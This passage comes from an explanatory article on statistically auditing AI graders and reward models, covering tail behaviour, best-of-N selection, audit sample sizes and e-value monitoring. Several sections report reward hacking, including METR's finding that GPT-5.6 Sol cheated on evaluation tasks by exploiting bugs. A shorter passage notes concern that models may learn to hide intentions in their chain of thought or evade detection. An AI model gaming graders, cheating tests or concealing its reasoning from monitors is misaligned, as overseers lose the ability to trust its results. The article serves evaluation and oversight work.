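2. Raise the total probability of replies that score above t to c/t, and lower the probability of the others slightly to make room. Within each group, keep the relative probabilities the same.
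3. The high-scoring replies now add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average score.
4. The KL cost is about (c/t) × ln((c/t)/P(U > t)), where P(U > t) was the original probability of a score above t.
5. Increase t. If the tail is heavy, the KL cost falls towards zero while the gain stays at least about c.

The last step works because heavy tails make high scores relatively common to begin with. If P(U > t) is 1/t², the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the result of dividing it by t shrinks as t grows. If P(U > t) is e^(−t), the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which cancels the division. The table gives the results for c = 10.

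| Score t | Share of replies above t after the change | KL cost if P(U > t) = 1/t² | KL cost if P(U > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the errors have a heavy tail and the true value has a light tail, the average score can grow without limit while the average true value stays close to where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because all the apparent improvement comes from errors.

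If the score is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no maximum, the average true value rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty. But they think real errors are probably not independent of true value. For example, a grader might be accurate on very good and very bad replies but make large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores can then go almost entirely to mediocre replies it overrates, even though the errors are light-tailed.

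The theorem shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. It also doesn't apply to a grader whose scores have a maximum. The company's grader can't have an infinite average score, but the KL limit of 3.6 would still allow its failure rate to rise to 53 per cent.

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random sequences. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to interpret. A search for texts with extreme scores found none that scored high enough to make the construction above worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails. But they measured the tail of the score, not of the error, and Zhou's later experiments showed that estimates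 of tail shape can easily mislead.

### Reward hacking without heavy tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also say that open reward models are often light-tailed on familiar prompts. They therefore had to create heavy tails to study, which they did by raising scores to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs. This leaves the ranking of replies unchanged but makes extreme scores far more influential in training.

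With a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose at first and then collapsed. This pattern is a sign of reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what the developers wanted. Replacing the KL penalty with one on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large values of π/π₀, made the two scores move together more closely. As its order parameter increases, Rényi divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which best-of-N selection limits to ln N. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but the heavy tails were artificial and the second score also came from a model, so the experiment can't show how often people would see such a collapse.

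Reward hacking can also occur when scores are bounded, though. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tested best-of-N selection on maths and multiple-choice questions with known answers, using scores between 0 and 1. As N rose to 1,024, the scores of the chosen answers kept rising, but accuracy typically rose at first and then fell. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) had already proved that best-of-N selection suffers from reward hacking when N is large.

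Hsu and colleagues propose choosing candidates at random, with higher chances for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. Their method favours high scores less strongly when many candidates score near the maximum, where they expect the scores to be least reliable. They call this concentration of high scores a heavy tail, although the scores are bounded. The number of candidates scoring near the maximum varied widely between prompts, so a single selection rule may be too aggressive for some and too cautious for others.

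A large N can also reduce the quality of training data. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 21.7 per cent when they drew 2 answers per prompt and 20.7 per cent when they drew 16, even though drawing 16 produced three times as many training pairs. They attribute the drop to accepted answers that were correct by luck. But the drop is small, and rare answers may be harder to learn from for other reasons.

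### When cheating counts as success

A program that scores software tasks is also a grader, and an attempt that passes by cheating is a false pass. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in June that its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how it scored such attempts. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic set-up.

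| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest and far outside the lowest estimate's confidence interval. METR considers none of the three robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it isn't a neutral compromise. The lowest estimate also depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, because any cheating it missed would have counted as success.

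METR published these results under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval, but it says the review didn't change its conclusions. An auditor with a similar problem should decide how to score cheating before looking at the results, and report how much the answer changes under other scoring choices.

### What an auditor can still do

The best remedy is to audit the outputs after selection or training. Suppose an auditor wants to certify a failure rate below 1 per cent under best-of-100. Using single replies, the auditor would have to show that fewer than 0.01 per cent of them fail, which takes about 30,000 clean labels. Using a random sample of the chosen replies would take only 299. The company needs a fresh sample after any further training or increase in N. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that more capable models' wrong answers were more likely to pass the grader,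 so an audit of an earlier model may understate its successor's failure rate.

If the auditor can't sample the chosen replies, the company can limit how strongly it selects. Result A allows up to 33 candidates per prompt if the failure rate must stay below 1 per cent. Choosing at random among the replies that pass would be even safer.

After training, the company could calculate π/π₀ for each reply and withhold any reply whose ratio is above 20. This would keep severe false passes to at most 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 per cent of all replies the model writes. But small changes in word probabilities multiply over a long reply, so this rule would probably block most long replies if training had changed the model much.

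Developers should also keep the audit's reference labels out of training. If they train on those labels, or keep adjusting the model until it passes the same audit, they optimize the model for the reference labels too. The auditor can avoid this by drawing a fresh random sample for each certificate and correcting for repeated attempts to pass.

A second automated grader is a poor substitute for human experts, even if developers never train against it. In Rao and colleagues' re-check, the better of two language-model judges found only about half as many false passes as the human experts did. Landesberg and Narayan's calibrated scores also failed on a deliberately unhelpful system.

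METR has a similar concern about monitoring. It welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR also said it might worry more if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

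## Reporting the result and re-checking it in use

Once the auditor has a bound, the company has to decide whether it can rely on the grader. It should set a limit before the audit, for example that at most 0.05 per cent of outputs may be severe false passes. The auditor then needs a lower confidence bound as well as an upper one. The lower bound is the rate at which a sample would contain at least as many failures as the auditor found with probability δ, so it lies above the true rate with probability at most δ. There are three possible outcomes:

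- The grader passes if the upper bound is below the limit.
- It fails if the lower bound is above the limit.
- Otherwise the evidence is insufficient.

With this limit, result A passes. Result B has lower and upper bounds of 0.014 and 0.092 per cent, so the evidence is insufficient. With 10,000 labels, a grader passes with at most one severe failure, fails with ten or more, and gets no verdict with two to nine. The auditor can use the full δ for each bound because the true rate is either above or below the limit, so only one kind of wrong verdict is possible.

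After result B, a company that wants to launch may be tempted to raise the limit to 0.1 per cent, which the grader would meet. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, rule this out. Their framework, from the company Scale AI, is for deciding whether a business can deploy an AI agent. If a sample is too small to give a precise enough upper bound on CVaR, evaluators must report insufficient evidence and may not relax the limit. They also may not adjust the system on the test cases and try again, because any change requires new cases. (The framework's own CVaR bound comes from the bootstrap, so it is 0 for a sample without losses. An auditor of a good grader should keep the rule and use a different bound.)

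Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on questions about patient records, with people reviewing the answers in which a system had the least confidence. The target was 76 per cent correct after review, assuming reviewers succeed 90 per cent of the time. One system, GLM-5.2, reached an estimated 76.2 per cent but didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5 per cent. An upper bound calculated the same way would be about 80 per cent. Because the target lies between these bounds, the evidence on GLM-5.2 is insufficient under the three-outcome rule, and reporting that the system had failed would be wrong.

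### The chance that a good grader passes

Before buying any labels, the auditor can calculate a table like this one, which is for 10,000 labels and a limit of 0.03 per cent. At this limit, the grader passes only if there are no severe failures, and fails if there are seven or more.

| True rate of severe failures | Pass | Insufficient evidence | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 90% | 10% | almost 0 |
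| 0.01% | 37% | 63% | almost 0 |
| 0.03% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 0.06% | 0.2% | 60% | 39% |
| 0.1% | almost 0 | 13% | 87% |

A grader with a true rate of 0.01 per cent is three times better than the limit requires, but it passes only 37 per cent of the time. More labels would let the auditor tolerate a few failures and still certify the same limit:

| Severe failures allowed | Labels needed to certify 0.03% | Chance that a grader with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
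|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 15,800 | 53% |
| 2 | 21,000 | 65% |
| 4 | 30,500 | 81% |
| 7 | 43,800 | 92% |

If the company can't afford more than 10,000 labels, it can consider setting a looser limit before the audit starts. The same grader would pass 74 per cent of the time at a limit of 0.05 per cent and more than 99 per cent of the time at 0.1 per cent.

Chatrath and colleagues ran into the same problem when they chose each system's threshold for human review on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Of the thresholds that just met the target on the first half, only 46 per cent met it on the second. When they aimed five percentage points higher on the first half, 95 per cent met the original target on the second.

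### What the report should state

Readers need the information below to check a bound. The second column gives an example of what they could miss without it.

| What the report should state | What a reader could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Population, including dates, languages and any selection of outputs | The bound is for single replies, but users see the best of 100, which can fail 100 times as often |
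| Loss scale and maximum, and when the company fixed them | The auditor picked the scale after seeing the results |
| Tail fraction β | Grader B's CVaR is 0.058 at β = 0.05 but 1 at β = 0.002 |
| Error probability δ | Result A's bound is 0.046% at δ = 0.01 but 0.023% at δ = 0.1 |
| Numbers of labels, violations and failures | With only 100 violations in the sample, the grader may miss 3% of them |
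| Sampling method | 10,000 replies from 100 conversations may tell no more than 100 independent ones |
| Missing labels | Counting 100 missing labels as failures would raise the bound from 0.03% to 1.2% |
| Label error and how the auditor estimated it | Labels with a 1% error rate can't certify a failure rate below 1% |
| Number of graders, prompts and thresholds tried | The auditor reported the luckiest of 20 |
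| Number of times the auditor checked the results | The auditor stopped at a lucky moment |
| Grader version, prompt and pass threshold | The company has since changed the grader |

Some of these figures will be uncertain, especially the label error. Chatrath and colleagues had to assume a success rate for human reviewers, so they reported the lowest rate at which each system would still qualify, which was 66 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 89 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna. An auditor can do the same for mistakes that the grader and the experts share, so that readers can judge whether the result is believable. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, result A still passes as long as severe violations that both miss make up less than 0.07 per cent of outputs.

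Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that each important record in an audit should also state whether the observation was complete, what population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. They cite a project that recorded digital fingerprints of 3,413 web addresses. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. A fingerprint of a truncated page can be accurate and impossible to forge, but it covers only the part the software read. Similarly, if a company's logs cut off long replies, experts auditing a grader could miss violations near the end.

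Ghanem and Al-Bander also discuss official guidance on who should carry out audits. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, requires those bodies to be impartial. A 2026 UK government toolkit for AI in the public sector mentions testing by people "independent from the AI project team", but doesn't specify how independent they should be. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three is the overall grade. An audit that takes its labels from a model in the grader's own family would get a low grade, even if an outside firm ran it.

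This guidance concerns the auditor's independence, but an independent auditor can still draw too small a sample. The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests is a useful model for the measurement itself.

### Checking more than once

After an inconclusive result, auditors naturally buy more labels, and many look at the results as they come in. The bounds so far don't allow for this, because each assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the auditor wants to certify a rate below 0.1 per cent and the grader's true rate is exactly 0.1 per cent. The auditor computes the exact binomial bound after every 1,000 labels, up to 10,000, and stops as soon as the bound falls below 0.1 per cent. The grader then passes about 10 per cent of the time, twice the intended δ. If the auditor kept buying labels forever, the grader would almost certainly pass eventually.

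More frequent checks make it more likely that at least one interval will miss the true value. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulated 200 audits and recalculated a 95 per cent interval for the success rate after each of 3,000 attempts. All 3,000 intervals contained the true rate in only 53.5 per cent of the audits. The researchers also calculated a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain the true value. They all did in 99.5 per cent of the audits, but the final intervals were wider on average.

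An auditor who plans exactly ten checks can instead divide δ by ten. A confidence sequence doesn't require a plan, so the auditor can stop, continue or buy more labels at any point.

### Testing by betting

One way to build a confidence sequence is to treat the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least m. Each label multiplies the money by

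1 + λ(m − L),

where L is 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise. The stake λ determines how much the auditor risks. The auditor can change it between labels but has to set it before seeing the next one.

Take m = 0.001 and λ = 0.5. A clean label multiplies the money by 1.0005, and a failure multiplies it by 0.5005. If the true rate is exactly 0.001, the average factor is

0.999 × 1.0005 + 0.001 × 0.5005 = 1,

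so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

Suppose the auditor plans to stop when the money reaches 20. In a fair or losing game, no stopping rule can raise the average final amount above the initial 1, so the probability that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks it. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, credit this result to Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. This bound lets the auditor pass the grader as soon as the money reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 0.05. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value, and its history over successive labels an e-process.

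With no failures, the money reaches 20 after 5,993 labels, compared with 2,995 for a fixed-size sample. Each failure roughly halves the money, and recovering takes about 1,400 clean labels. A higher stake reaches 20 sooner if there are no failures but loses more with each failure. At the highest possible stake, a single failure loses everything, and the test becomes the ordinary zero-failure test.

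For result B, the money ends at about 9, so the grader doesn't pass, although its ordinary upper bound of 0.092 per cent is below the limit. Even the best constant stake would have raised the money to only about 10. The order of the labels also matters. If all four failures had come after the first 5,993 labels, the money would have reached 20 by then and the grader would have passed.

The auditor gets an upper bound on the failure rate by playing this game against every possible value of m at once. The bound is the lowest m against which the money has reached 20. For result A with λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.06 per cent, twice the ordinary bound. A second set of games, with bets that the rate is higher than m, gives the lower bound.

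The game also works if L is a loss between 0 and 1 and m is the average loss. Dividing the resulting bound by β gives a bound on CVaR. For result B with λ = 0.5, the average loss is at most 0.000875, so CVaR is at most 0.0175. This is slightly tighter than the exact binomial method's bound of 0.018, and the auditor can check the results at any time. For result A, which has no small losses to tighten the bound, the bound is 0.012 instead of 0.006.

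A confidence sequence protects only against the error from checking results repeatedly. The labels must still come from independent random draws, and the grader and the mix of outputs must stay the same.

### Why CVaR is hard to backtest

After the audit, the company could label a small random sample of new outputs each day and test whether the CVaR it reported still holds. Banks call this kind of check backtesting. A bank forecasts the VaR and CVaR of its next day's losses, and regulators later compare the forecasts with the actual losses. For VaR, they only need to count the days when the loss exceeded the forecast.

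CVaR is harder to re-check. We can compare forecasts of an average by scoring each one on its squared distance from the losses that follow, because the true average has the lowest expected score. *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2022) cites a 2011 result by Tilmann Gneiting that no score has this property for CVaR.

Suppose half of a month's outputs are in English and half in German. The grader has a loss of 0.5 on every English output. It has a loss of 1 on 2.5 per cent of German outputs and 0 on the rest. At β = 0.05, the CVaR is 0.5 in each language. But a quarter of the worst 5 per cent of all outputs have a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0.5, so the overall CVaR is 0.625.

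If a suitable score existed, a forecast of 0.5 would have a lower expected score than 0.625 in both English and German. The expected score over all outputs is the average of the English and German scores, so 0.5 would also have a lower expected score overall. But the correct overall answer is 0.625, so no suitable score can exist.

Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that scores do exist for VaR and CVaR together. If v is the forecast VaR and c is the forecast CVaR, which must be above zero, one such score is

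(v + (L − v)+ / β) / c + ln c.

By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the expected value of the expression in the outer brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, where it equals the true CVaR, C. The expected score is then C/c + ln c, which is lowest when c = C. An auditor could use this score to compare two methods of predicting next month's tail.

### Monitoring CVaR with e-values

To test a single forecast, Wang and colleagues use the same formula to set up a bet. Each new loss gives the e-value

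e = (L − v)+ / (β(c − v)),

and the tester's money is multiplied by 1 − λ + λe. If v is correct and c is at least the true CVaR, e averages at most 1, so the bet is fair or losing. If c is too low, e averages more than 1 even when v is wrong, because no threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives a value below the true CVaR. The losses don't have to follow the same distribution every day.

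The earlier grader that gives scores has a VaR of 0.3 and a CVaR of 0.5. A loss of 0.6 gives e = 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 30, and any loss up to 0.3 gives e = 0. With a stake of 0.02, an e of 30 multiplies the money by 1.58 and an e of 0 multiplies it by 0.98. If the money reaches 20, the company should conclude that the reported figures no longer hold. The probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

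This guarantee depends on the forecast VaR. If the company reports the correct CVaR of 0.5 but a VaR of 0.2, e averages about 2.06 and the money grows quickly. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) gives a version that needs no VaR forecast, but the money grows more slowly when the reported CVaR is too low.

A pass/fail grader that errs on fewer than 5 per cent of outputs avoids this problem, because its VaR is known to be 0. If the company reports result A's CVaR bound of 0.006, a severe false pass with a loss of 1 gives an e-value of about 3,333, which doubles the money at a stake of 0.0003. If all severe false passes have a loss of 1 and their rate rose tenfold from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, the money would typically reach 20 after about 1,700 labels, or 17 days at 100 labels a day. If the rate only doubled, it would take about 26,000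 labels, or more than eight months. This kind of monitoring is therefore good for catching a sharp deterioration but poor for catching a mild one.

Ruodu Wang, one of the method's inventors, describes a test on daily returns of the NASDAQ stock index from 2005 to 2021. The test rejected forecasts based on a normal distribution within months of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. It took longer to reject forecasts based on heavier-tailed distributions, but eventually rejected those too. The only forecast it did not reject was a deliberately cautious one, set 10 per cent above one of the heavy-tailed forecasts.

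Wang suggests using several alarm levels. The company could label more outputs when the money reaches 5 and stop relying on the bound when it reaches 20. The chance of a false first alarm is up to 20 per cent, which is acceptable if the alarm only leads to more labelling. Oestmann and Dickhaus also note that waiting for the money to reach 1/δ often makes these tests very conservative, so users sometimes choose lower thresholds.

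### Changes that call for a new audit

The company shouldn't wait for an alarm if it knows that something has changed. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes that require only a new calculation from those that require re-scoring saved results or running the system again. For a grader, the equivalent steps are:

| Change | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|
| Different limit, β or δ | Recalculate from the same labels |
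| New policy or severity scale | Have experts re-grade the saved outputs, unless the old labels already determine the new grades |
| New prompt, pass threshold or model for the grader | Run the new grader on the labelled outputs and compute a new bound |
| New chatbot, further training or a larger N in best-of-N | Draw a new random sample and buy new labels |
| New languages, products or groups of users | Draw a new sample, and have people check these outputs until the audit is complete |

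Recalculating with a new limit is legitimate only if the reason for the change has nothing to do with the result.

Some changes happen without the company's knowledge. For example, a supplier may update the grader's underlying model without changing its name. The company can detect this without new labels by running the grader on the same labelled outputs every month and comparing its verdicts with the earlier ones. If more verdicts change than normally do between two runs of the same grader, the auditor should compute a new bound. This check can't reveal a change in what users ask or how the chatbot replies, so the company also needs to keep labelling random samples of new outputs.
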